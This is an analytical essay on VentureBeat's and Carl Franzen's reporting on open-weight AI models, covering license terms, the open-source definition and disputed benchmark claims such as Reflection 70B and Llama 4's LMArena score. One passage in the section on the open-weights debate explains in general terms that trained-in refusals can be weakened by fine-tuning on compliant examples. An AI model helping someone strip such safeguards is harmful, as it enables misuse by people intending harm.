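# Carl Franzen's VentureBeat coverage of open-weight AI models from Meta, Mistral and others

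## Who Carl Franzen is and what he has covered

Carl Franzen is the executive editor of VentureBeat, an American news site about technology for businesses. Since 2023 he has reported on AI models that anyone can download, at first mostly from Meta and the French company Mistral AI and more recently from Chinese developers. On his website he calls himself a writer, editor and "ai strategist". The earlier work he lists there includes an investigation for Talking Points Memo into the online campaign that stopped two American copyright bills, SOPA and PIPA. He also writes a newsletter, Prompt Scene, about artists who work with AI. The only VentureBeat piece among his highlights is an essay on AI video as a revolution in filmmaking, so he apparently does not advertise his regular coverage of downloadable language models. Gage (2026) profiled him in *Recipe Card* in August 2026 alongside VentureBeat's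 editorial director, Michael Nuñez, and noted that the two cover the same topics.

Matt Marshall, who had covered venture capital for the San Jose Mercury News, launched VentureBeat in September 2006. His staff biography, VentureBeat's *Matt Marshall*, lists him as both CEO and editor in chief. The site's readers are largely people who choose, buy or build software for companies. An unsigned newsletter from April 2024, VentureBeat's *The AI Beat*, introduced the week's news as releases "in the enterprise tech/B2B [business-to-business] space". The first reason it gave for excitement about Meta's new Llama 3 model was that companies could use it commercially "without paying Meta a dime". Readers choosing a model for their company want to know whether they may use it, how good it is and what it will cost to run. They are less concerned with the harm a stranger might do with the same model,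 which is relevant when judging what the articles leave out.

### Weights and what it means to publish them

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them. The weights start out more or less random. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or word fragment) in a text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the prediction slightly better. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. Whatever a model learns in training is stored in its weights. To answer a prompt, the program turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights to get a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, and repeats.

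Franzen has explained parameters in different ways. In September 2023, in VentureBeat's *Meta quietly releases Llama 2 Long AI*, he described them as values that "the algorithm can change on its own as it learns". In April 2024, in VentureBeat's *Llama 3 launches alongside new stand-alone Meta AI chatbot*, he called them "the connections between artificial neurons within each model". The later version is easier to picture, though strictly a weight is a number that sets how strong a connection is.

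When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model offline and without asking the developer. They can also inspect its internal workings, share copies, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to change its behavior. For example, a law firm could fine-tune a model on its contracts without sending them to anyone.

The hardware needed to run an open-weight model varies widely. At two bytes per weight, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 takes up about 140 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits, shrinks a model but makes it somewhat less accurate. At four bits per weight, the same model needs about 35 gigabytes. VentureBeat reported in December 2025 that the smallest models in the Mistral 3 family could run in 4 gigabytes of video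 memory when quantized. The family's flagship, Mistral Large 3, has 675 billion parameters and needs nearly 340 gigabytes even at four bits per weight, so most companies that use it will rent servers.

The developer of a proprietary, or closed, model keeps the weights on its own computers. The customer submits a prompt through a programming interface and receives an output, according to Fortune's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch denies IPO rumors* (2025). The developer can change the price, replace the model with a newer version or close an account. A single company may sell proprietary models and give away open-weight ones, as Mistral does. Mistral drew criticism in 2024 when it released several closed models on Microsoft's cloud service after partnering with Microsoft.

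Much AI reporting, VentureBeat's included, uses "open source" for open-weight models, meaning models whose weights people can download. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition, reserves the term for work that anyone may use, study, modify and share for any purpose. The developer of an open-weight model may attach conditions to the download, as Meta does with Llama, which is why Franzen put "open source" in quotation marks in his Llama 3 report. The developer may also withhold the training data. Mistral Large 3 comes under Apache 2.0, a standard open source license with few conditions, but the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry records no information about the data used for its initial training or fine-tuning. A programmer can therefore use and alter the model freely but can't rebuild it or check what went into it. Mistral AI's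 *Mixtral of experts* (December 2023) used a more exact term, announcing Mixtral 8x7B as a model "with open weights".

### The argument over open weights

Supporters of open weights usually argue first that they make models easier to scrutinize. An outsider who tests a closed model sees only its answers, and the developer can alter the model between tests. With the weights, a university or regulator can keep one version fixed, test it as often as it likes and examine what happens inside. Mistral AI argues on its website that open models let public institutions and companies audit AI systems for flaws and detect misuse. The benefit is real, but VentureBeat's Mistral 3 report overstated it by crediting open models with "complete transparency into how AI systems make decisions". Access to 675 billion weights is far from enough to explain why a model gives a particular answer, and an auditor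 without the training data cannot trace an error to its source.

If the license permits it, any hosting company can offer the same open-weight model, so hosts have to compete on price. A customer with enough work to justify the hardware can run the model without a host. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, told VentureBeat that customers often build a prototype on a closed model, find it "way too slow and way too expensive", and come back a few months later. He also said that a small model can do the job in more than 90% of cases, especially after fine-tuning. Lample was selling the alternative, and VentureBeat quoted no customer who supported his claims. A company that runs a free model itself still has to pay for the computers and the engineers who maintain them, which may cost more than a subscription if its use is light or irregular.

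Open weights also make customers less dependent on a handful of American firms. A company or government with its own copy of a model can keep using it if the developer raises prices, withdraws the version or goes bankrupt. Mistral has benefited from concern about this dependence in Europe, where its partners include the French army and the government of Luxembourg. But a copy only protects the customer against losing the current model, and the developer can still decide not to make the next one downloadable.

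The main argument against open weights is that a release is permanent. An operator who discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can patch the model or take it offline for every user at once. Nobody can do that once thousands of people have copied a set of weights. The developer can delete its download page and forbid harmful uses in the license, but it can't see what happens on a private machine. VentureBeat's newsletter raised the point in a parenthesis about Meta's license terms, in a list of reasons to be excited about Llama 3: "who would stop you from doing what you will with it?"

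Critics add that users can strip out the guardrails, the measures that make a model refuse harmful requests. Some guardrails are separate filters that check the model's inputs and outputs, and anyone running the model at home can leave those off. Others are refusals that the developer has trained into the weights, and users can weaken these with more training, on examples in which the model complies. This fine-tuning takes far less data and computing power than training a model from scratch. Supporters don't really dispute this. Mistral AI presents it as an advantage, since developers with the weights "can customise the guardrails" instead of accepting the choices of a "black-box" provider. A hospital could use this freedom to get frank answers about drug overdoses, and so could a person planning to poison someone.

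So the disagreement is mostly about how much harm that freedom adds. When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Platformer asked in *Meta unleashes its Llama* whether open models would lead to more harm than closed ones. People also prompt closed models into misbehaving, and much dangerous information is already in libraries. Losing a model's guardrails matters little if the model can't give real help with, say, a cyberattack, but if it can, that help is permanently available to everyone. The case against open weights therefore gets stronger as open models improve, even though their supporters celebrate that improvement. Lample told VentureBeat in December 2025 that Mistral's models were "a little bit behind" closed ones and "catching up fast". He meant this as good news for customers, and it probably was for most of them.

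### The articles and their authors

The articles examined run from September 2023 to September 2026. The evidence that Franzen wrote them is stronger for some than for others. His byline is on the articles about Reflection 70B, Llama 3.3 and the three Chinese models. *Meta quietly unveils Llama 2 Long*, an entry on the technology news index Techmeme, credits him with the report on that model. A blog that reposted the opening of the Llama 3 report in April 2024 also credits it to him.

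Four other VentureBeat articles show no author on their pages. Two are the reports on Llama 4. The other two, *Mistral shocks AI community as latest open source model eclipses GPT-3.5 performance* and *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, concern Mistral. Slashdot's *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance*, which reposted part of the leak story, credits only VentureBeat. Both Mistral articles carry illustrations from Midjourney, an image generator that puts the user's account name at the start of the file name. In both cases the name is "cfr0z3n", which also appears in an image on Franzen's author page. Franzen very likely made the pictures and quite possibly wrote the articles, but an editor may illustrate a colleague's work, so it is safest to credit all four articles to VentureBeat.

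| Date | Subject | Evidence of authorship |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Llama 2 Long, a Meta model for long texts | Techmeme names Franzen |
| 11 December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B, from Mistral | No byline; image file name suggests Franzen |
| 31 January 2024 | Leak of an unreleased Mistral model | No byline; image file name suggests Franzen |
| 18 April 2024 | Llama 3, from Meta | Repost names Franzen |
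| September and October 2024 | Reflection 70B, from the startup HyperWrite, and the dispute over its test scores | Franzen's byline |
| December 2024 | Llama 3.3, from Meta | Franzen's byline |
| April 2025 (two articles) | Llama 4, from Meta, and the complaints that followed | No byline |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI | Franzen's byline |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3, from Z.ai | Franzen's byline |
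| September 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from Xiaomi | Franzen's byline |

Some of VentureBeat's best-known reports on open-weight models are missing from the table. Sean Michael Kerner wrote the one on the launch of Llama 2. It remains unconfirmed who wrote the reports on Llama 3.1 and Mistral 3. The Mistral 3 page has no byline, and Nuñez covers the same topics as Franzen, so the subject matter doesn't identify the writer. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) dates that release to 2 December 2025. Whoever wrote it, VentureBeat's report on the release is useful background on the business case for open models.

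Nearly all the articles in the table report a new model and its maker's claims about it, which makes them easy to compare. The points of comparison are whether each article gives the license terms, who produced the test scores, and whether the article mentions possible misuse. The Llama 2 Long article is the exception. According to its headline, Meta released a model, but the article describes a research paper and mentions no download.

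The table doesn't reliably show how often Franzen does any of these things. It covers a small part of three years' work and leans toward prominent releases. Reflection 70B and Llama 4 are included partly because they caused arguments, so controversy is probably more common in the table than in his usual coverage. The table has no articles from between November 2025 and August 2026. Its shift from Meta and Mistral to Chinese companies partly reflects who was releasing strong models and partly which articles happened to be picked.

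It is also hard to separate Franzen's own judgment from VentureBeat's habits using these articles alone, since other editors may have changed the text or written the headlines. Every article in the table is about an open-weight model, or at least one that VentureBeat presented as open. If Franzen is enthusiastic about these models, he may be just as enthusiastic about new closed models from OpenAI or Google. Checking this would require comparing these articles with his reports on closed models.

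## How the articles describe licenses

A company that downloads a model's weights may use them only as the developer's license allows. In their articles on Llama, Franzen and VentureBeat usually describe the licensing only as "open source". Franzen seems to have had doubts about the term at first. He put it in quotation marks once in his September 2023 article on Llama 2 Long, two months after the Open Source Initiative had objected to Meta's use of it, and did so again in his Llama 3 report. By December 2024 he had dropped the quotation marks, introducing Llama 3.3 as Meta's "latest open-source multilingual large language model".

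Franzen was more careful with the license terms themselves. In one paragraph of his Llama 3.3 article, he named the Llama 3.3 Community License and explained that companies may use, alter and redistribute the model without paying royalties. He wrote that they must credit it with a phrase such as "Built with Llama" and obey a policy against harmful uses, and that organizations with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate license from Meta. Kowatek reposted the full article in *Meta launches Llama 3.3, shrinking powerful 405B open model*, and *Meta's Llama 3.3 Delivers More Processing for Less Compute*, from ETCentric, quoted its sentence on the user limit.

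The other articles describe licenses more briefly. VentureBeat's Mixtral report gives the license as Apache 2.0 and notes that it allows commercial use. In November 2025 Franzen explained that Moonshot AI requires very large users of Kimi K2 Thinking to give credit. The April 2025 launch report on Llama 4 has the least detail. It mentions only the user limit, in a parenthesis about Meta's strategy for its earlier models, so readers had to guess that the limit still applied.

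### What Meta permits

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) lets licensees use, copy, modify and redistribute the weights without paying royalties, and they own the modifications they make. But if the products of a company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in total in the calendar month before the model's release, the company has no rights until Meta grants them, and Meta can refuse "in its sole discretion". The count happens once for each version, so a company that passes 700 million a year later can keep using Llama 4.

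Few companies have enough users to reach the license's threshold. When Llama 2 came out with the same threshold, Fortune (2023) wrote that it seemed to shut out a few of Meta's social media competitors, such as Snapchat, which had 750 million users. Franzen's sentence about Llama 3.3 is correct, but it omits the date of the user count and the possibility that Meta will refuse a license. VentureBeat's Llama 4 report is less accurate. It describes such companies as contacting Meta for "special paid licensing terms", but the license mentions no price and promises no terms, and a company in Snapchat's position would care more about a refusal than about a fee.

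Most of the other conditions apply when a company passes the model on or builds it into a product. It must supply a copy of the license and display "Built with Llama" prominently. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the first few sentences of an "about" page are prominent enough, but a footnote or the last page of a four-page article isn't. If a company uses Llama to train or improve another model and then distributes that model, the new model's name must begin with "Llama". This applies even to a model that contains none of Llama's weights because it was trained from scratch on text that Llama generated. Meta banned such training for Llama 2 and Llama 3 but has allowed it since Llama 3.1. Neither the Llama 3.3 article nor the Llama 4 report mentions the naming rule, which might be the most annoying condition for a startup that wants to sell models under its own brand.

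Meta also restricts what people do with the model in private. It bans using Llama to operate critical infrastructure, and gives the example of an electric company that wants help managing a city's grid. A company that sues anyone claiming that Llama 4 infringes its intellectual property loses its license the day it files. Meta can end the license if a company breaches any condition, and the company must then delete its copy.

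The most drastic restriction is easy to miss because it comes near the end of a separate document, the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. Meta withholds all rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people who live in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released are multimodal, so the exclusion covers the whole release. Europeans may still use products that others build with Llama 4, and an American company may sell such products in Europe and have its European staff work on them.

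VentureBeat's launch report doesn't mention the exclusion. The Dutch news site IO+ reported it and suggested that Meta wanted to avoid the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The policy for Llama 3.3 contains the same clause, but Franzen's omission of it there is excusable. When a developer, ptrdvn, asked in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?* whether the clause covered Llama 3.3, Meta's staff replied that the model handles only text.

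### Llama and Mixtral against the definition

Of the ten points in the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, the fifth prohibits discrimination against persons or groups, and the sixth prohibits discrimination against fields of endeavor. Llama 4's license fails the fifth because it discriminates against the largest companies and Europeans, and it fails the sixth because it bans using the model to run critical infrastructure. The European Open Source AI Index (2025) accordingly lists the license as "not an OSI recognised open license". In a forum thread that began with the Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, one contributor quoted the European exclusion and asked people to stop calling Llama 4 open source.

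Meta has been inconsistent about whether its models are open source. Its FAQ answers the question "Are Llama models open source?" by describing "a bespoke commercial license", without saying yes or no. When Mark Zuckerberg announced Llama 4, he said that Meta's goal was to build the world's leading AI and "open source it". VentureBeat called the statement "carefully worded" only because of what it implied about the models' performance, and didn't question the term "open source", although Meta's FAQ gave grounds for doing so.

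Apache 2.0 meets all ten points, and the Initiative has approved it. Anyone may use, modify and sell the licensed work for any purpose, with no limit on the number of users. People who redistribute it must include the license, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed. Its clause about lawsuits is narrower than Meta's. A user who claims in court that the work infringes a patent loses the patent rights granted by the license but keeps the copyright license. VentureBeat was therefore right about the license when it called Mixtral open source.

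Whether Mixtral is an open source *model* is less clear. In 2024 the Initiative published a separate definition for AI systems, which requires the weights, the training code and detailed information about the training data. Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, pointed out that the definition doesn't require the full datasets, because sharing them can be difficult. Mistral didn't publish enough about Mixtral's training to meet the definition.

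Meta also discloses little about its training data. The European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.3* entry describes the data as "nowhere disclosed or documented", apart from a line calling it a mix of publicly available online data. Franzen quoted the words "publicly available" but didn't tell readers that the data itself was undisclosed. Neither model is open source by the stricter definition, and "open-weight" is the accurate term for both.

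Part of the trouble is that lawyers wrote the older licenses for software, which a programmer can rebuild from the source code alone. OpenMDW (2026), a Linux Foundation project, offers a single license meant to cover a model's weights, code, documentation and data. By August 2026, the project had found 48 groups of releases from 12 publishers using the license. But it covers only what a developer releases, so a developer can adopt it and still keep the training data secret.

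Reporters can address this briefly. Ars Technica's July 2024 report on Llama 3.1, for example, called "open source" a contested term. Franzen hints at the same dispute with quotation marks, but a reader who hadn't heard of it wouldn't know what they were for.

### What a company could do with each model

One hypothetical software company has two million users and is based in either Chicago or Munich. Another, an American company, had 800 million users in March 2025, the month before Llama 4 came out.

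| Company | Llama 4 | Mixtral 8x7B | What VentureBeat's launch reports told it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized, in Chicago | May use, modify and sell products with it, subject to the credit, naming and use rules | May do the same; must keep the license and notices if it redistributes the model | That it could use both, but not Meta's rules |
| Mid-sized, in Munich | Has no right to run or modify it; may use other companies' products that contain it | Same as in Chicago | That it could use Mixtral; nothing about the European exclusion |
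| 800 million users | Has no rights unless Meta agrees | Same as in Chicago | That it could use Mixtral; the user limit, only in connection with earlier Llama models |

The Chicago company would have come to little harm, because it would have learned that it could use Llama 4 and could have found out about the credit requirement and the use policy from Franzen's earlier article on Llama 3.3. VentureBeat would have misled the Munich company by describing the two models as "available today for developers to download and begin using". A manager there who relied on this might have had engineers build a prototype that the company had no right to run. Its lawyers would presumably have caught the problem before launch, so the company would probably have wasted some weeks of work.

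Franzen could fairly reply that his readers mainly need to know whether they may use a model commercially, and that few of them care how a nonprofit defines "open source." Even the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) acknowledges that open weights are immediately valuable to companies that want independence from a particular vendor. Licensing may not be his readers' biggest worry. In a survey of 1,411 developers for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), respondents named the cost of infrastructure and computing as an obstacle more often than any other, at 27%.

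I'd expect such readers to be happy with the paragraph on Llama 3.3's license, which answers their question and gives the main conditions.

 

The article is weaker on cost. Franzen estimated that choosing Llama 3.3 over the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 could save up to $600,000 in graphics processors at $25,000 each. He presented this as back-of-the-envelope math, but he subtracted the lowest memory figure anyone had claimed for a 70-billion-parameter model (4 gigabytes) from the highest for the larger one (1,944 gigabytes). It would be fairer to compare the low ends of the two ranges he cited, 243 and 42 gigabytes. The larger model would then need four 80-gigabyte processors and the smaller one, a saving of $75,000.

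The same reply doesn't work for the Llama 4 report. European readers needed to know whether a company could use the model commercially, and the report gave them the wrong impression.

### Licenses in 2026

It has become hard to predict a model's license terms from the company that made it. Mistral released Mixtral under Apache 2.0 in 2023, but in July 2024 it limited Mistral Large 2 to research and other noncommercial uses unless the customer bought a license. In December 2025 it released its largest Devstral 2 coding model under a modified version of MIT, another standard open source license, and barred companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. That cap excludes far more companies than Meta's does. A manufacturer with $300 million in annual sales could use Llama 4 for free, but would need a deal with Mistral to run the largest Devstral 2. Mistral still releases some models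 under Apache 2.0, such as Clipstral, a small model for searching images and video that appears in AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* news listing.

Fewer open models meet the Open Source Initiative's requirement for training data than its requirement for licenses. In August 2026 Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the "data recipe" that the Initiative asks for. Mozilla confusingly printed this result beside the ten points of the older definition, which don't mention training data. The requirement comes from the newer definition for AI. The sixteen are only a selection, and meeting the requirement is possible, since Mozilla's chief technology officer praises a Swiss public consortium in the same report for releasing a model's weights, data and training code. The Initiative found that half of the ten most-used models in an earlier edition of Mozilla's report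 had a license it approves.

Meta has switched to the more exact term "open-weight", which it used in the title of *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026). The model, released on October 15, 2026, has 816 billion parameters and is designed for coding and agents. Three days earlier, Meta had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, without releasing its weights. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, quoted Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, as saying that for reasons of safety and capability "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models". In August, Meta had released a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0. Meta's models now range from a standard open source license to fully closed, much like Mistral's.

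It is unconfirmed whether Franzen covered Muse Spark Open or Mozilla's count, so it is unclear whether he has changed his terms as Meta has. The choice of words has legal consequences in Europe, where the AI Act exempts free and open models from some paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk. Constantin thought the exemption rewards splits like Meta's between open and closed models, though a license with commercial restrictions may not qualify. Meta says "many developers" can use Muse Spark Open for free under "limited commercial terms", but a company has to read the license to find out whether it is one of them.

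## How the articles handle benchmark claims

On launch day, the developer's own benchmark scores are usually the only evidence of how good a model is. Franzen and VentureBeat usually report those scores, credit them to the developer, and publish a second article if outsiders dispute them. Franzen explained this practice in VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B model maker breaks silence amid fraud accusations* (2024), writing that the site had neither the time nor the resources to run its own tests and that most developers it had covered "have so far been forthright".

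Benchmark scores are less standardized than they look. For example, a model's score on MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, depends on how the tester words the prompt and which replies count as answers. According to Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), many developers publish too little about their prompts for an outsider to recreate them, and some have tested internal versions of their models.

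Franzen often calls such tests "third-party benchmarks". The phrase is accurate in that someone other than the developer wrote the questions, but a reader could easily think someone else also ran the test.

### Reflection 70B

Matt Shumer, chief executive of the startup HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B on September 5, 2024. He described it as a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that checked its own reasoning for mistakes before answering. He posted a chart of scores and called it the world's top open-source model. Franzen's launch article for VentureBeat (2024) began "There's a new king in town" and said near the end that the balance of power in generative AI appeared to have shifted.

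Franzen later wrote that he had credited the scores to Shumer. He credited the chart to Shumer, but he also wrote without attribution that the model "has been rigorously tested across several benchmarks" and that it consistently beat Meta's Llama models. VentureBeat tried the demo with questions the demo site suggested, such as how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". The model answered correctly after more than a minute. This was weak evidence, since a developer is unlikely to suggest questions that its model gets wrong.

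On September 7, two days after the weights were published, Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, reported that Reflection's MMLU score was the same as that of the older Llama 3 70B and well below that of Llama 3.1 70B, the model Shumer said he had improved. Shumer blamed a faulty upload of the weights. He then gave Artificial Analysis access to a private version, which did better but still fell short of his claims. The testers didn't have this version's weights and warned that they couldn't verify which model was answering them. Users also found evidence that Shumer's interface sometimes passed questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance*.

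On Sunday evening a user on X accused Shumer of fraud. At 11:02 the next morning, VentureBeat added a correction at the top of its launch article to report that outside testers had failed to reproduce the scores and to mention the accusation. It left the text below unchanged, including the word "king". VentureBeat's first follow-up called Reflection the "self-proclaimed king" of open source models. That was a little unfair to Shumer, who wrote "top" in his quoted posts; "king" came from the launch article.

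The follow-ups were otherwise much more careful. They set out what Artificial Analysis had and hadn't been able to check, and mentioned users who defended the model. Franzen also reported that Shumer had invested in Glaive, the startup that supplied the training data, and had not disclosed this at launch. The launch article had praised Glaive for several paragraphs. When Shumer apologized on September 10 for getting ahead of himself, Franzen pointed out that he still hadn't explained what went wrong.

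Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, who had given Shumer the original scores, published a post-mortem in October. He blamed a bug in the evaluation code for inflating some of the results, and released the weights, training data and code so that others could check the new ones. VentureBeat printed both sets of scores:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Original (%) | Revised (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
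| MMLU | Knowledge of many subjects | 89.9 | 90.94 | +1.04 |
| GPQA | Advanced science | 55.3 | 55.6 | +0.3 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 91 | 89.02 | −1.98 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 79.7 | 70.8 | −8.9 |
| GSM8K | School-level word problems | 99.2 | 95.22 | −3.98 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 90.13 | 87.63 | −2.5 |

Franzen described the corrected performance as "slightly lower, but still strong", which understates the drop in the mathematics scores. On GSM8K, the share of wrong answers rose about sixfold, from 0.8% to 4.78%. Chaudhary said he had reproduced all but two of the original scores. Franzen reported that Yuchen Jin, whose company had hosted the model, objected that at least four had changed.

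The revised scores also came from the people who had made the model. The MMLU score had gone up, although Artificial Analysis had found in September that the model scored no better than Llama 3 on that test. Franzen didn't mention this conflict, but he reported a Reddit user's suspicion that Chaudhary could have spent the intervening month training a new model to support his story. Anyone can use the October files to test the October model, but not to prove which model produced the September scores.

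### Llama 4

VentureBeat was more cautious when Meta released Llama 4 on April 5, 2025. In its launch article, VentureBeat (2025) italicized "in its class" in Meta's boast about Scout, the smaller of the two models released, and concluded that the new models were near the top for their size but not necessarily setting records. Independent tests supported this. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, which combines many benchmarks into one score, ranks Maverick, the larger model, 15th of the 101 models it tracked at the time.

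The article then listed Meta's scores under verbs such as "Outperforms" and "Beats". The newsletter article *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* instead described Meta as "claiming performance superior to closed competitors". The difference matters most for Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, because Meta was still training it and nobody outside the company could check its scores. According to Lockwood's *Llama 4*, Meta abandoned the model before release because it performed poorly.

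Within days, VentureBeat published a follow-up on the complaints. The most serious was an anonymous post, supposedly by a Meta researcher, alleging that managers had suggested mixing benchmark questions into the training data. A model trained this way can score well by memorizing answers. VentureBeat called the post unverified and asked Meta about it. It also quoted a public statement by Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, that the claim that Meta had trained on test sets was "simply not true".

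Other complaints were easier to check. In one user's test, Maverick solved 16% of the 225 coding tasks in the aider polyglot benchmark, far fewer than older models of similar size. Al-Dahle attributed uneven results to hosting companies that hadn't yet set the models up properly. *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (Willison, 2025) partly supports this explanation, reporting that Scout produced "complete junk output" through one service and a short but coherent answer through another.

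The follow-up also quoted criticism of Scout's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Meta advertised 10 million tokens, which the launch article had called "unmatched" and ideal for long documents. Andriy Burkov, who has written books on AI, called the figure "virtual" because Meta hadn't trained the model on prompts longer than 256,000 tokens. VentureBeat could have raised this at launch, since Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gives the training length. Meta argued that Scout could generalize to longer texts, and reported good results at finding a detail planted in a long text.

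Following a long text is harder than finding one detail in it. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported results from a test by the fiction site Fiction.live that asks models about complicated stories. At 120,000 tokens, little more than 1% of Scout's advertised limit, Scout got 15.6% right, Maverick 28.1% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 90.6%.

### The LMArena version

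The follow-up's best-documented complaint was about LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having people vote between two anonymous answers. Meta had promoted a rating of 1417 for Maverick, enough for second place. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, pointed out that the rated model differed from the one people could download. Meta had optimized the rated version for conversation. Lambert called the results "fake", though he thought the downloadable model was "quite smart".

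Meta partly disclosed the difference in its launch post, which attributed the rating to "an experimental chat version". Willison missed those words when he reported that Maverick ranked second, and he later had to correct his report. VentureBeat's launch article didn't mention the ranking.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons on April 8. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized to suit human preferences, and announced a change to its rules. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the old rules hadn't specifically forbidden customized versions. The downloadable Maverick ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, though The Decoder cautioned that score differences between models were often marginal.

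Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) described a broader problem in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard in March, just before the Llama 4 launch, and that LMArena let some developers do this without publishing every result. Any rating depends partly on luck, because it is affected by which questions and voters a model happens to get. If a developer tests several equally good versions and publishes only the highest score, that score will, on average, be higher than if the developer had tested just one.

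To test this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 20 points either way. If that is a 95% interval, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average through luck alone. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality too, which would increase the gain from picking the best. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the hidden versions' scores, so they couldn't measure how much Meta gained. Many of them work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and has its own models on the leaderboard.

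In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. His statement went further than LMArena's. It supports Lambert's complaint and suggests that the problem extended beyond LMArena. It doesn't support the separate accusation that Meta trained on test questions, which remains unproven.

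### An error in VentureBeat's comparison

The Llama 4 launch article also contains a mistake unrelated to Meta's honesty. A table comparing Behemoth with two reasoning models lists MMLU scores of 82.2 for Behemoth, 90.8 for DeepSeek R1 and 91.8 for OpenAI's o1. Earlier, the article had given 82.2 as Behemoth's score on MMLU Pro, a harder test.

*MMLU-Pro* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, describes it as having more reasoning questions than MMLU and ten answer choices instead of four, so blind guessing earns about 10% instead of 25%. Models' accuracy was 16% to 33% lower on it than on MMLU. To compare Behemoth with R1 fairly, VentureBeat needed R1's MMLU-Pro score, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) give as 84.0 in *DeepSeek-R1*.

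| Comparison | Behemoth | DeepSeek R1 | R1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As VentureBeat printed it | 82.2 (MMLU Pro) | 90.8 (MMLU) | 8.6 points |
| Both on MMLU Pro | 82.2 | 84.0 | 1.8 points |

DeepSeek gave no MMLU Pro score for o1, so VentureBeat should have left that cell of its table blank. The article concludes that Behemoth "trails both" R1 and o1. Behemoth does trail R1, but by 1.8 points, much less than the table shows, and the claim about o1 is unsupported. The 1.8-point gap may not mean much, since each developer ran its own test and Behemoth was unfinished.

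The article also credits R1-32B, a smaller model, with scores that match the full R1's in DeepSeek's paper. The MMLU mistake made Meta look worse, so haste is a more likely explanation than favoritism. The article has no correction to the table.

### Early headlines and later corrections

Critics can argue that launch-day coverage spreads claims before anyone has tested them, and that fewer people read the correction. Other outlets do repeat VentureBeat's framing. ETCentric's *Meta Unveils Multimodal Llama 4 Models, Previews Behemoth* borrowed its line that the models were "the fruits of that reckoning" at Meta over DeepSeek's success. It is not known how many readers of the Reflection launch article saw the correction.

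VentureBeat deserves credit for how it corrected the Reflection article. It posted a notice at the top four days after the launch and two days after the first bad test result. Techzine's *Reflection 70B benchmarks were false* had also called the model the new leader in its original report, and added its correction a day later than VentureBeat. The Decoder (2024) updated its report that day too. VentureBeat then kept covering the story for a month, longer than many outlets would for a model from a small startup.

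Franzen's explanation that VentureBeat lacked resources is a reasonable one for not running tests. It doesn't explain why he called the model "rigorously tested" instead of attributing that claim to Shumer. His other reason, that most developers had been forthright, is weaker. If VentureBeat doesn't test models, it relies on other people's checks to know which developers were honest, and nobody had yet had time to check Shumer's claims.

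Readers could download Reflection immediately and wanted to know about it, so there was a reason not to wait for a test. Franzen could have published the same day and said in the first paragraph that the scores were Shumer's own and nobody had confirmed them. I think that would have prevented most of the harm. The Llama 4 article came closer to doing this in its prose, although its table was wrong.

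Independent scores have also become easier to find soon after a launch. By April 7, 2025, two days after Maverick's release, Artificial Analysis had scored it at 49 on its index of seven tests, against 53 for DeepSeek V3. VentureBeat's follow-up cited individual users' tests instead, so the Llama 4 articles don't show a move toward independent indexes. A year later, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) included scores for three leading Chinese models released the previous week. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro scored 54 each and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52, against 60 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

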